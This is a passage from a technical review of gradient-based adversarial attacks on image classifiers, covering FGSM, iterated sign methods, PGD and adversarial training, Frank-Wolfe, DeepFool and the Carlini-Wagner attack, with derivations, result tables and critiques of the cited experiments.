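Goodfellow and colleagues print a version in which y also multiplies ε·‖w‖₁. This is presumably a mistake, since it would make the attack lower the loss whenever y is −1. They trained logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of images perturbed by FGSM with ε = 0.25.

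The guarantee does not hold for linear models with more than two labels. Each label has its own weight vector, and usually no single perturbation lines up with all of them. Lyu and colleagues note that finding the worst perturbation is difficult even for linear regression, because it means maximising a convex function, which can have several local maxima.

### Results in 2014, and the comparison with L-BFGS

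The method did nearly as well on models for which it had no guarantee. Goodfellow and colleagues reported these results:

| Model | Dataset | ε | Error | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The shallow softmax model is logistic regression extended to more than two classes. These budgets are large by later standards. On MNIST, 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white. Goodfellow and colleagues justified this by noting that the pixels are essentially either ink or blank and that people can still read the altered digits. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to preprocessed images with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it isn't directly comparable with a budget such as 8/255.

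Like the L-BFGS attack, FGSM needs white-box access, but it computes only one gradient per image and uses only the signs of its components. It stores no curvature estimates, runs no line search and has no constant c to tune. However, it does not search for the smallest perturbation that changes the classification. It moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient by the full ε, even if a tenth of that would have been enough. On MNIST, its perturbations had a root mean square size of up to 0.25, while those of the L-BFGS attack averaged no more than 0.14.

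This trade made adversarial training practical. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network with equal weight on the loss for clean digits and the loss for FGSM examples. Adversarial training reduced its error from 89.4% to 17.9% on FGSM examples and from 0.94% to 0.84% on clean digits. Networks trained with random noise within the same budget still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of FGSM examples.

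### Curvature inside the budget

The linear approximation ignores how the gradient changes between the clean input and the edge of the perturbation budget. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that, for a smooth loss, the gap in loss between a sign step and the best l-infinity perturbation shrinks in proportion to ε². Halving a small budget therefore halves the expected increase in loss but cuts the error to about a quarter.

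At a fixed budget the error can still be large. Balles, Pedregosa and Le Roux (2020), in *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent*, derive a bound for minimisation that, with the signs reversed, guarantees a single attack step at least

J(x + δ, y) ≥ J(x, y) + ε·‖g‖₁ − (ε²/2)·L

Here L limits how quickly the gradient can change. If each input value has its own limit on curvature, L can be as large as the sum of those limits, so curvature adds up over many dimensions just as the small changes in the linear argument do. For a CIFAR-10 picture with a limit of 1 for each value and ε = 8/255, the last term is about 1.5, which is how much the loss rises when the probability of the correct label falls from 0.9 to 0.2.

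In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) measured how far a single step falls short of a repeated attack on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. They used a variant of FGSM that lowers the loss for the label the model considers least likely. Over 1,000 images, the single step achieved on average 19% of the loss that the repeated attack achieved. (They write that it gets "within 19%" of the optimum, but they treat a fall to 7% as a deterioration, so the number must be the share achieved.) The cosine similarity between the two attacks' perturbations averaged 0.13, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The gradient at the clean image was enough to fool the model on most images, but it was a poor guide to the highest loss within the budget.

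### Models that resist only single steps

Adversarial training with FGSM lowers the loss at one perturbed point per image. It can do this by making the model robust throughout the allowed set, or by bending the loss near the clean image so that the gradient there leads to a harmless point. Suppose an image has one pixel, and the loss is 0.1 at the clean value, 0.05 at +ε and 3 at −ε. If the loss rises slightly to the right of the clean value before falling, FGSM moves right and finds a loss of 0.05. Training then uses this low loss, although the model is still vulnerable at −ε.

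Tramèr and colleagues found this effect in a version of Inception v3 that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on single-step examples. The share of the achievable loss that a single step reached fell to 7%, and the cosine similarity to 0.02. The average length of the gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the loss hadn't simply become flat. The table shows how often each model gave the wrong top label with ε = 16/256.

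| Attack | Ordinary model | Model trained on single steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Single step, computed on the model itself | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Single step, computed on Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Random half-step, then one gradient half-step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient half-steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

Examples made on a different network fooled the trained model more often than examples made with the model's own gradients. The random half-step moves every pixel up or down by ε/2 at random before the attack computes its one gradient. On the trained model this worked better than using a gradient for both halves, so the gradient at the clean image gave a worse first step than a random choice. On an Inception ResNet v2 trained in the same way, however, two gradient half-steps remained slightly ahead, at 41.6% against 37.5%.

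Training on examples with a random half-step didn't solve the problem either. An MNIST model trained this way correctly classified over 90% of such examples but only 18.0% of those made by PGD with 20 steps. Tramèr and colleagues then used other, fixed models to generate some of the training examples, because training could not distort those models' gradients. This improved resistance to transferred attacks but left the models vulnerable to white-box attacks with several steps or a random start.

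Later researchers found that the failure can begin suddenly during training, and named it catastrophic overfitting. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a CIFAR-10 model on FGSM examples with ε = 8/255. Within one pass through the training data, the model's robust accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5%, though it still resisted FGSM. Pan then repeated the training, saving the weights more often. Over one interval of 100 batches, the cosine similarity between the training attack and a PGD perturbation fell from 0.82 to 0.00, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. Even a three-step PGD attack with small steps did not reveal the collapse, because robust accuracy under that attack was 86%.

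Pan attributes the collapse to a drift in the weights that barely affects the training loss. Moving in a straight line from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, yet removed 69–77% of the robustness. Minimising the training loss therefore does little to reverse the drift. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) proposes instead that the model overfits to the perturbation as if it were a backdoor trigger, which is a pattern that a model has learned to associate with a particular response. The two accounts may be compatible, since the backdoor account describes what the model learns and Pan's explains why training doesn't undo it.

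Proposed remedies include random starts and step sizes that adapt during training, both of which *SORA* reviews. Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever robustness on held-out images drops sharply. When the training method also kept the outputs for clean and perturbed images close together, no run collapsed with the reset, whereas half the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without it. The reset does not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training.

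### What remains of the linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested their linearity hypothesis by varying ε along the FGSM direction for an MNIST digit. The scores changed in nearly straight segments and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of ε, which contradicts the view that adversarial examples occupy tiny pockets. The hypothesis could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models, since networks trained on the same task may all resemble the same linear classifier. On examples that both models got wrong, a shallow softmax model gave the same wrong label as a maxout network 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only near particular points and is much less linear, the corresponding figure was 54.3%.

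*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) presents the most direct evidence against the linear explanation. Its method finds every point where a piecewise linear network changes slope along the line between two inputs. Clean images and their FGSM examples lay in different linear regions, and the network was more nonlinear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. The paper goes too far in concluding that this falsifies the assumption behind the explanation, because a function can cross many regions while its slope changes only slightly, and FGSM requires only that the overall trend continue. The finding does rule out the simplest version of the explanation, in which the clean image and its adversarial example share one linear region.

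The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) also cites Tabacof and Valle, who found shallow classifiers more vulnerable than deep ones, as evidence against the linearity hypothesis. This result doesn't seem to contradict the hypothesis, since shallow classifiers are generally more linear than deep ones.

The calculation for linear models still holds, as does the weaker claim that the gradient at the clean input is often enough to find an adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves a version of this claim for fully connected networks with two or more layers and random weights. With high probability, a gradient step that is small compared with the input reverses the sign of the network's output. General geometric arguments had already explained why adversarial examples should be common, but not why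 such a simple method finds them. The theorem doesn't cover trained weights, and Tramèr and colleagues showed experimentally that training can make the gradient at the clean image misleading.

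## Repeated steps inside a box (2016 to 2018): I-FGSM, PGD and Frank-Wolfe

FGSM uses a single gradient, computed at the clean image, to choose a point at the edge of the budget. If the gradient changes along the way, an obvious repair is to take a shorter step and then compute the gradient again. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, did this with what they called the basic iterative method, now better known as I-FGSM. It starts from δ = 0 and repeats

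δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇J(x + δ, y)))

The original I-FGSM experiments measured brightness in whole levels from 0 to 255 and moved each pixel by one level per step (α = 1). For a budget of ε levels, the number of steps was ε + 4 or 1.25·ε, whichever was smaller, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. This rule of thumb allowed enough steps to reach the edge of the budget while keeping the computation manageable.

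### A new linear problem at every step

Suppose the attack has reached some perturbation δ, and let g be the input gradient at x + δ. For a further small change s, the loss is approximately J(x + δ, y) + g·s. This approximation is only reliable nearby, so the attack limits each entry of s to α. The new perturbation must also stay within the budget, which gives

maximise g·s over s, subject to |sᵢ| ≤ α and |δᵢ + sᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

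As in the derivation of FGSM, the attacker can solve the linearised problem one pixel at a time. Each pixel should move in the direction of its gradient's sign until it has gone a distance α or reached the edge of its range, which is what a sign step followed by clipping does. Each step of I-FGSM therefore solves the linearised problem exactly over the part of the budget where every pixel is within α of its current value. FGSM is the special case of one step with α = ε.

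The limits on valid brightness fit in easily, because they only narrow each pixel's range. If x′ is a pixel's value after the sign step, Kurakin and colleagues replace it with

min{255, x + ε, max{0, x − ε, x′}}

"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" tested FGSM and I-FGSM against Inception v3 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. FGSM halved the model's top-1 accuracy even at the smallest values of ε, but raising ε to 32 reduced it little further. I-FGSM did better than FGSM for ε below 48 and then stopped improving. FGSM caught up at larger ε, largely because it altered the images so much that people could no longer recognise them.

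In a smaller experiment, Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images, photographed them with a phone and gave the photographs to the classifier. The table shows the classifier's top-label accuracy on the original files and on the photographs.

| Attack | Files, ε = 4 | Files, ε = 16 | Photographs, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 33.3% | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| I-FGSM | 12.7% | 28.4% | 49.0% |
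| Least-likely label | 9.8% | 1.0% | 60.0% |

Each experiment used about a hundred randomly chosen images, so differences of up to about ten points could be due to chance. The least-likely-label attack takes the same number and size of sign steps as I-FGSM, but it lowers the loss for the label to which the model originally gave the lowest probability. Its big advantage on the files at ε = 16 must therefore come from the loss and not the optimiser. This agrees with what Carlini and Wagner found for their own attack.

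Iterated attacks fool the model more often than single-step attacks when it receives the digital images directly, but less often when the images are printed and photographed first. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterated attacks rely on subtler patterns, which printing and photographing are more likely to destroy. Iterated attacks also do worse than single-step attacks when their images are tried on a different model.

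### Clipping, and what happens with very large steps

For a point u outside an l-infinity budget, finding the nearest allowed point means minimising the squared straight-line distance

(δ₁ − u₁)² + (δ₂ − u₂)² + …, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Each term of the squared distance contains only one coordinate, and each coordinate is constrained separately, so the problem splits into one problem per coordinate, as lecture slides from the University of Waterloo show. The closest allowed number to uᵢ is uᵢ itself if it lies between −ε and ε, and otherwise the nearer of those two limits. Clipping each pixel is therefore the exact Euclidean projection onto the box. It remains exact when the valid pixel range is added as a constraint, because each pixel is still restricted to a single interval.

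The sign is then the only difference between the PGD update and the textbook update. As the two-pixel classifier showed, even this difference disappears if a single step from the clean image is large enough. According to Cevher, α·|gᵢ| must exceed ε for every pixel. Each pixel then overshoots its limit, and clipping returns it to ε or −ε depending on the sign of its gradient, which gives the same result as FGSM.

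The required α depends on the gradient entry with the smallest magnitude. With a gradient of (0.8, −0.001) and ε = 0.03, a raw-gradient step with α = 1 gives (0.03, −0.001) after clipping. It gives the FGSM perturbation, (0.03, −0.03), only when α reaches 30. If an entry is exactly zero, no step size can satisfy the condition, but the raw-gradient step leaves that pixel unchanged, as FGSM does by convention.

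An attack that repeats very large steps can fail to converge. For a one-pixel image whose loss peaks at δ = 0.3ε, the first step overshoots the peak and clipping sets δ to ε. The gradient there points back, so the next step overshoots in the other direction and clipping sets δ to −ε. The attack then alternates between these two values forever without approaching the peak.

Small raw-gradient steps, by contrast, can leave the input almost unchanged. Gu (2021), in *L4.2 Adversarial Robustness*, notes that the textbook method is highly sensitive to the gradient's size, which can be tiny. The gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the correct label. In the two-pixel classifier, it equals (−4, 3) times the probability of the wrong label. If the score z were 10, this probability would be about 0.000045, and a raw-gradient step with α = 0.01 would move the first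 pixel by less than 0.000002. A sign step with the same α would move it by 0.01, however confident the model was. Mądry and colleagues say they chose sign steps because this made the step size easier to set.

There is also a more formal argument for the sign. If the gradient can't change too quickly, with L as the limit measured in the l-infinity norm, then

J(x + δ + s, y) ≥ J(x + δ, y) + g·s − (L/2)·‖s‖∞²

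For any step length, a sign step with clipping maximises the right-hand side. Cevher finds the best length with a line search. An attack with a fixed α skips this search, so the loss is not guaranteed to rise at every step.

### PGD as half of a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues began by stating what a robustly trained model should achieve. With θ for the model's weights, they posed the problem

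minimise, over θ, the average of [ max J(x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

where the average runs over images and their labels. The inner maximisation is the fixed-budget problem, solved separately for each image, and the outer minimisation is adversarial training. Problems of this form have a long history in robust optimisation, which Mądry and colleagues trace back to the statistician Abraham Wald.

A perfect attack would find the highest loss within the budget. If that loss is below ln 2, or about 0.69, the correct label has a probability above one half everywhere in the box, so no allowed perturbation can make the model misclassify the input. A weak attack underestimates the highest loss, and training then lowers that underestimate rather than the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples with ε = 8/255. It classified 95.1% of FGSM examples correctly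 but none of those made by PGD. When trained on PGD examples instead, the same network classified 56.1% correctly under FGSM and 45.8% under PGD.

To train on these examples, Mądry and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights while holding δ fixed, even though the best δ changes whenever the weights change. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, shows that this method is valid if the loss is continuously differentiable and δ is a true maximiser. Cevher adds that the maximiser must be unique for the result to be the gradient of the inner maximum. A ReLU network attacked with PGD does not meet these conditions, so Mądry and colleagues relied on the experimental finding that the loss on adversarial examples fell consistently during training.

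PGD uses the same update as I-FGSM but starts from a point chosen uniformly at random in the box. The random start helps when the gradient at the clean image is misleading, as it was in the models that Tramèr and colleagues studied. It also lets an attacker run PGD from several starting points and keep the best result. During training, Mądry and colleagues used only one start per image, since each image got a new one on the next pass through the data.

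On CIFAR-10, they trained with seven steps of two brightness levels and a budget of eight. A pixel can then travel at most 14 levels, so one that starts at the bottom of its 16-level range cannot reach the top. The strongest CIFAR-10 test took 20 steps of the same size, which is more than enough to cross the range. For tests at other budgets, they used 100 steps of 2.5·ε/100. The total distance of 2.5ε is also more than the range's width of 2ε.

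### The search for higher maxima

Because the loss is not concave, a single run of PGD might stop at a poor local maximum. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from many random starts on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, using both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. In one set of runs from 20 starts around the same image, the loss rose fairly consistently and soon levelled off at similar values.

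Mądry and colleagues then took five images from each dataset and ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each image until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers, and were much lower on the adversarially trained networks. They show the spread in histograms but do not quantify it.

The runs had ended at different maxima. These were about as far apart as random points in the box would be, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees. Along the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. Some of the perturbations pointed against the gradient at the clean image, so no method that relied on that gradient alone would have found them.

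From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find significantly better maxima than PGD, and they called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. They acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher losses might exist, but argued that gradient methods would struggle to find them.

If 3 in every 100,000 starting points led to a much higher maximum, 100,000 independent starts would have a 95% chance of finding it. But in a high-dimensional box, a region can take up a tiny share of the volume even if it is restricted in only a few dimensions. A region that covers half the range of 20 pixel values and the full range of all the others takes up only about a millionth of the box. The experiment would probably miss a maximum that PGD could reach only from such a region.

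Even a narrow spread of losses can matter when the result is a count of mistakes. Mądry and colleagues tested their adversarially trained MNIST network with different numbers of steps and starts, using ε = 0.3:

| Steps | Starts | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

The strongest attack found a mistake on 10.7% of the images, and the weakest on 6.8%. Some images evidently lie so close to the decision boundary that a slightly higher maximum of the loss changes the classification. More restarts therefore improved the attack even though the losses were concentrated.

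Restarts offer less protection against a fault that affects every run. When Mądry and colleagues attacked the same MNIST network with an l2 budget, PGD failed to find adversarial examples even at ε = 4.5, but an attack that uses only the model's labels showed that the network was much more fragile. They think the network's first layer, which had learned to turn pixels on or off at a threshold, may have hidden the useful gradients. This result contradicts the hope that a model which resists PGD will resist all existing attacks. It does not refute the narrower conjecture, because the label-only attack is not a first-order method.

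The word "universal" is therefore best read as a prediction about other gradient attacks under an l-infinity budget, supported by experiments on a handful of images. The prediction doesn't set an upper limit on the loss. The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* explains that a gradient search gives a lower bound on the inner maximum, an exact combinatorial method finds the maximum itself, and a convex relaxation gives an upper bound. Only the last two can prove that a model is safe within a budget. However, exact methods need a lot of computation, and Gu puts the practical limit of standard solvers at about 100 hidden units.

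### Frank-Wolfe: averaging the corners of the box

If a step takes the perturbation over budget, PGD projects it back into the allowed set. The Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which dates from 1956, never leaves that set, so it needs no projection. *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) turned the algorithm into an attack.

At each step, the algorithm linearises the loss at the current point and finds the allowed perturbation v with the highest linearised loss. This is the problem that FGSM solves, so under an l-infinity budget the answer is the corner

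v = ε · sign(g)

where g is the gradient at the current point. Moving all the way to v would repeat the corner-to-corner jumps described above. The algorithm instead moves a fraction γ of the way:

δ ← (1 − γ)·δ + γ·v

A weighted average of two points in the box also lies in the box, so the attack stays within the budget without clipping. Chen and colleagues still clip to the valid pixel range. They also replace g with a running average of gradients, m ← β·m + (1 − β)·g, to steady the choice of corner. If the attack takes one step from the clean image with γ = 1, it is FGSM.

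Each update adds a sign step, γε·sign(m), to δ and subtracts γδ, which pulls the perturbation back towards the clean image. Chen and colleagues consider this pull the main advantage of their method because it encourages small perturbations.

To measure progress, they use the Frank-Wolfe gap, which is the largest rise in the linearised loss still available within the budget. For an l-infinity budget it works out as

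gap = ε·‖g‖₁ − g·δ

A pixel adds nothing to the gap if its gradient is zero or if it is already at the edge of the box that its gradient points towards. Every other pixel increases the gap. When the gap is zero, the perturbation is a stationary point, where no small allowed move raises the loss to first order.

Chen and colleagues prove that, with a suitable constant γ, the smallest gap reached during T steps is at most

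√(2·C·L·D²·Δ / T), with C = (3 − β)/(1 − β)

Here L limits how quickly the gradient changes in the l2 norm, D is the greatest l2 distance between two allowed perturbations, and Δ is the difference between the starting loss and the best possible loss. Halving this bound takes four times as many steps. The theorem guarantees that the attack comes close to a stationary point, where the loss may be far below its global maximum.

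The proof requires a smooth loss, and a ReLU network doesn't have one. Chen and colleagues defend the assumption by citing evidence that batch normalisation, a standard component of image networks, makes the loss smoother. That evidence concerns changes to the weights, and they extend it to changes in the input by analogy. The bound is also loose in high dimensions, with D about 52 for a 299 by 299 pixel colour image at ε = 0.05. Momentum loosens the bound further by raising C from 3 to 21 at β = 0.9, although Chen and colleagues found that it sped up the attack in practice.

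Their experiments used targeted attacks on 1,000 MNIST images with ε = 0.3 and 250 ImageNet images with ε = 0.05. FGSM succeeded on 21.5% of the MNIST images and 1.2% of the ImageNet images, while the other three attacks succeeded on all of them. The table shows the average number of steps those three attacks needed and the average l-infinity size of their perturbations. MI-FGSM is I-FGSM with momentum.

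| Attack | MNIST steps | MNIST size | ImageNet steps | ImageNet size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2 | 0.277 | 8.7 | 0.049 |
| MI-FGSM | 4.0 | 0.279 | 5.0 | 0.049 |
| Frank-Wolfe | 3.3 | 0.256 | 4.8 | 0.019 |

Chen and colleagues credit the small ImageNet perturbations to the absence of projection, but the step sizes could explain them just as well. Starting from the clean image, Frank-Wolfe with a constant γ can perturb the image by at most ε·(1 − (1 − γ)^t) after t steps. With the ImageNet settings of ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, the limit after five steps is 0.0205, close to the reported average. PGD and MI-FGSM used steps of 0.03, so two steps in the same direction already exceed ε. The smallest step they tried for these attacks was 0.01, twice the size of Frank-Wolfe's first step. A fair test would include sign attacks with smaller steps.

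Momentum may also account for much of the reduction in steps. On ImageNet, Frank-Wolfe needed 4.8 steps and MI-FGSM needed 5.0, and both use momentum. PGD, which doesn't, needed 8.7.

Frank-Wolfe is more distinctive with an l1 budget, because each step moves towards a corner of the allowed set, and each corner is a perturbation that changes a single pixel value. A few steps can therefore change only a few values. Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks*, compared it with PGD on a CIFAR-10 network that classified 94.37% of clean images correctly. With an l1 budget of 64/255 and ten steps, Frank-Wolfe changed 2.8 values per image on average and reduced accuracy to 92.08%. PGD spread the same budget over nearly all 3,072 values and reduced accuracy only to 94.19%.

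Korotkova and Katrutsa also report a lead for Frank-Wolfe on a vision transformer, but this looks like a copying error because all four accuracies for the ten-step attack, and the average number of changed values, are identical to those for the other network. After five steps, the transformer's accuracy at the largest budget was still 97.21%. They also tested more elaborate versions of Frank-Wolfe, including one that can take weight away from a badly chosen corner, and found no significant gain.

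### What the signs add up to

I-FGSM and Frank-Wolfe look like different algorithms, but with the right step sizes their final perturbations have the same form. Suppose I-FGSM takes T steps of size ε/T from the clean image, and let s₀, s₁ and so on be the sign vectors it computes along the way. Leaving aside the valid pixel range, it ends at

δ = (ε/T)·(s₀ + s₁ + … + s_(T−1))

which is ε times the average of the T sign vectors. No entry of an average of signs can be larger than 1 or smaller than −1, so the perturbation never leaves the budget and clipping to it has no effect.

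A pixel reaches the edge of its range only if its gradient has the same sign at every step. If the sign is negative at k of the T steps and positive at the rest, the pixel changes by ε·(1 − 2k/T) in total. With ten steps and a budget of 8/255, one negative step leaves it 6.4/255 from its starting value.

Kurakin and colleagues ran I-FGSM with steps that add up to more than ε, which allows a little more movement. At ε = 32, they took 36 steps of one brightness level, so a pixel can take two steps in the wrong direction and still finish at its limit, but not three. They noticed that their iterated attacks did not always end at the limit.

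The final perturbation of Frank-Wolfe is also an average of sign vectors, with weights that depend on γ. Number the steps from t = 0 and set γ = 1/(t + 1), so that the fractions are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The first step goes all the way to the FGSM corner. The second moves halfway from there to the next corner, which gives both corners equal weight, and the third moves a third of the way to another corner, which gives all three equal weight. After T steps, the perturbation is

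δ = ε · (s₀ + s₁ + … + s_(T−1))/T

The more usual choice, γ = 2/(t + 2), weights the corners in the proportions 1, 2, 3 and so on, so later gradients count for more. With a constant γ below 1, the clean image also keeps a weight of (1 − γ)^T.

I-FGSM and equal-weight Frank-Wolfe have the same formula, but they compute their gradients at different points, so they usually get different signs. I-FGSM moves outwards from the clean image in equal steps, while Frank-Wolfe first jumps to a corner and then makes smaller and smaller corrections. The table shows four steps of each attack on the one-pixel image whose loss peaks at 0.3ε, with positions in multiples of ε.

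| After step | I-FGSM | Frank-Wolfe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 |

I-FGSM gets three positive signs and one negative, while Frank-Wolfe gets two of each. Neither can end on the peak, because an average of four signs can only be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. With T steps, the possible end points are 2ε/T apart, so more steps bring them closer together. An attacker can also vary the step size during the attack, as APGD does.

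In the two-pixel classifier the gradient's signs never change, so with a budget of 0.1 both attacks end at (−0.1, 0.1), the point FGSM reaches with one gradient. The extra gradients help only where the loss curves enough to reverse some of the signs.

### What the path shows about robustness

Evaluations usually report only whether an attack succeeded in the end. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of PGD to see whether its path reveals how robust a model is. The study used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and a network with two convolutional layers. One copy of the network had ordinary training, and two had adversarial training with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. PGD with 20 steps and three random starts gave these accuracies:

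| Training | Clean images | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

To measure the paths, Durgule ran PGD from one random start on 3,000 images that each model had classified correctly. At every step he recorded the loss and the cosine similarity between successive gradients, which shows how steadily the attack keeps its direction. He also recorded the first step at which the model misclassified the image.

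The loss curves of the two adversarially trained models were similar, ending at averages of 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule contrasts this small difference with the gap of nearly 60 points in robust accuracy and concludes that the loss curve is a poor sign of robustness. However, he measured the losses at a budget of ε = 0.1, where the models' robust accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, whereas the 60-point gap appears at ε = 0.2. One would expect two models that are about equally robust at the tested budget to have similar losses.

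His measurements of gradient direction support the conclusion better. At the first step, the average cosine similarity was 0.758 for the model trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the model trained at 0.2, which means the gradient changed direction much more sharply in the second model. The two models still resisted attacks of size 0.1 about equally well, so a steady gradient did not indicate a weaker or a stronger model.

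Durgule found that the step at which a model first fails separates the models most clearly. This is partly true by definition, because an image that survives all 20 steps counts towards robust accuracy under that run. The separation between the two adversarially trained models also can't be large at ε = 0.1, since dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy suggests that about 85% of correctly classified images survive in one model and 89% in the other. Failure times can still distinguish a model that fails immediately from one that fails only after ten steps, a difference that final accuracy hides. Comparing the same two models at ε = 0.2, where their accuracies clearly differ, would be a natural next test of whether the shape of the loss curve is related to robustness.

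## Smallest-change attacks after L-BFGS (2015 to 2026)

I-FGSM, PGD and Frank-Wolfe all require a budget set in advance. Other attacks still searched for the smallest change, but were designed to avoid the search over c, the most computationally demanding part of the L-BFGS attack.

### DeepFool: stepping to the nearest boundary

Let h(x) be a score that is positive when the model gives the correct label and negative when it gives the other one. If h is linear with gradient w, the shortest way to the boundary h = 0 runs straight along w, and the smallest l2 perturbation that gets there is

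δ = −(h(x)/‖w‖₂²)·w

A network's score isn't linear, so DeepFool replaces it with its linear approximation at the current point, moves to where the approximation is zero, and repeats until the label changes:

x ← x − (h(x)/‖∇h(x)‖₂²)·∇h(x)

With a single input, this is x − h/h′, which is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. The Newton step behind L-BFGS is used to find a minimum instead, so it needs second derivatives. With many inputs, the linearised equation has infinitely many solutions, and DeepFool takes the one closest to the current point. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues identify this as the normal flow method, a known root-finding technique.

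In the two-pixel classifier, h is the score z, which starts at 0.7, and the gradient (4, −3) has a squared length of 25. DeepFool's first step is −0.028 · (4, −3), or (−0.112, 0.084), which has length 0.14. The L-BFGS attack finds the same perturbation, but only with the right value of c. The perturbed input lies on the boundary, where the model still outputs A, so DeepFool multiplies its final perturbation by 1.02 to cross the boundary.

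When there are more than two labels, DeepFool estimates the distance to each wrong label's boundary and heads for the nearest, which takes a gradient for every label. For other norms it divides by the dual norm. The l-infinity version is

x ← x − (h(x)/‖∇h(x)‖₁)·sign(∇h(x))

This is a sign step whose size is the estimated distance to the boundary, or 0.1 in the two-pixel example.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with FGSM on six networks. FGSM's perturbations were 3.5 to 25 times as long as DeepFool's in the l2 norm. Part of this gap comes from the set-up, because FGSM is designed for the l-infinity norm and they ran it with a single ε, large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images.

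Each DeepFool step goes to the boundary nearest the current point, and after the first step this choice no longer depends on the original image. If the boundary curves, the steps can end further from the original than necessary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the method greedy and do not guarantee that it finds the smallest perturbation.

### The Carlini and Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner went back to the penalised form and examined each of its parts. Their l2 attack solves

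minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ) over δ, subject to 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

where f is a targeted margin loss. With Z for the scores that the network computes before it converts them into probabilities, and t for the target label,

f(x′) = max( (highest Z among the other labels) − Z_t, −κ )

If κ = 0, f is positive while another label leads and zero once the target leads. A larger κ makes the attack continue until the target leads by κ, which produces a more confident mistake.

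They chose this loss after testing seven candidates on MNIST. With randomly chosen targets, the margin loss gave an average l2 distance of 3.47, compared with 4.35 for cross-entropy, and both always succeeded. Three losses that used the probabilities directly succeeded only 44% to 55% of the time.

To explain the failures, Carlini and Wagner examined the straight line from a clean image to its adversarial example. The target's score rises almost linearly along this line, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at first and then steep. A loss based on the probability has a tiny gradient at the clean image, so the attack makes progress only if c is very large. Once the curve steepens, the same c makes the loss far outweigh the perturbation's size in the objective. For one of these losses, the average c was a million. The slope of the margin loss stays roughly constant, so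 one value of c works throughout the search.

Carlini and Wagner extend this explanation to cross-entropy, where it is less convincing. A targeted attack lowers −ln(p_t), where p_t is the target's probability, and this loss falls steadily as the target's score rises, even while p_t is very small. The tiny gradient occurs with a different loss, the cross-entropy of the correct label, when the model is confident. A more likely reason for the longer perturbations, as noted for the L-BFGS attack, is that cross-entropy also lowers the scores of labels that would not have been predicted anyway.

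To keep pixels in the valid range, the attack optimises a new variable w instead of δ:

x + δ = ½·(tanh(w) + 1)

Tanh lies between −1 and 1, so every pixel lies between 0 and 1 and any unconstrained optimiser can be used. A pixel that is exactly 0 or 1 would need an infinite w, so Carlini and Wagner adjust the scale slightly. They also tried clipping after every step, which can disrupt optimisers that use momentum, and clipping inside the objective, which removes the gradient of any pixel that has gone out of range. With the margin loss, the average distances were 3.47 for tanh, 3.41 for clipping after each step and 4.11 for clipping inside the objective, so the change of variables, though convenient, isn't what makes the attack strong.

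The optimiser is Adam, which keeps a running average m of the gradients and a running average v of their squares, separately for each entry. Apart from a correction in the first few steps, it repeats

w ← w − α·m/√v

In 92% of cases, 1,000 steps came within 5% of the best result that Adam eventually reached.

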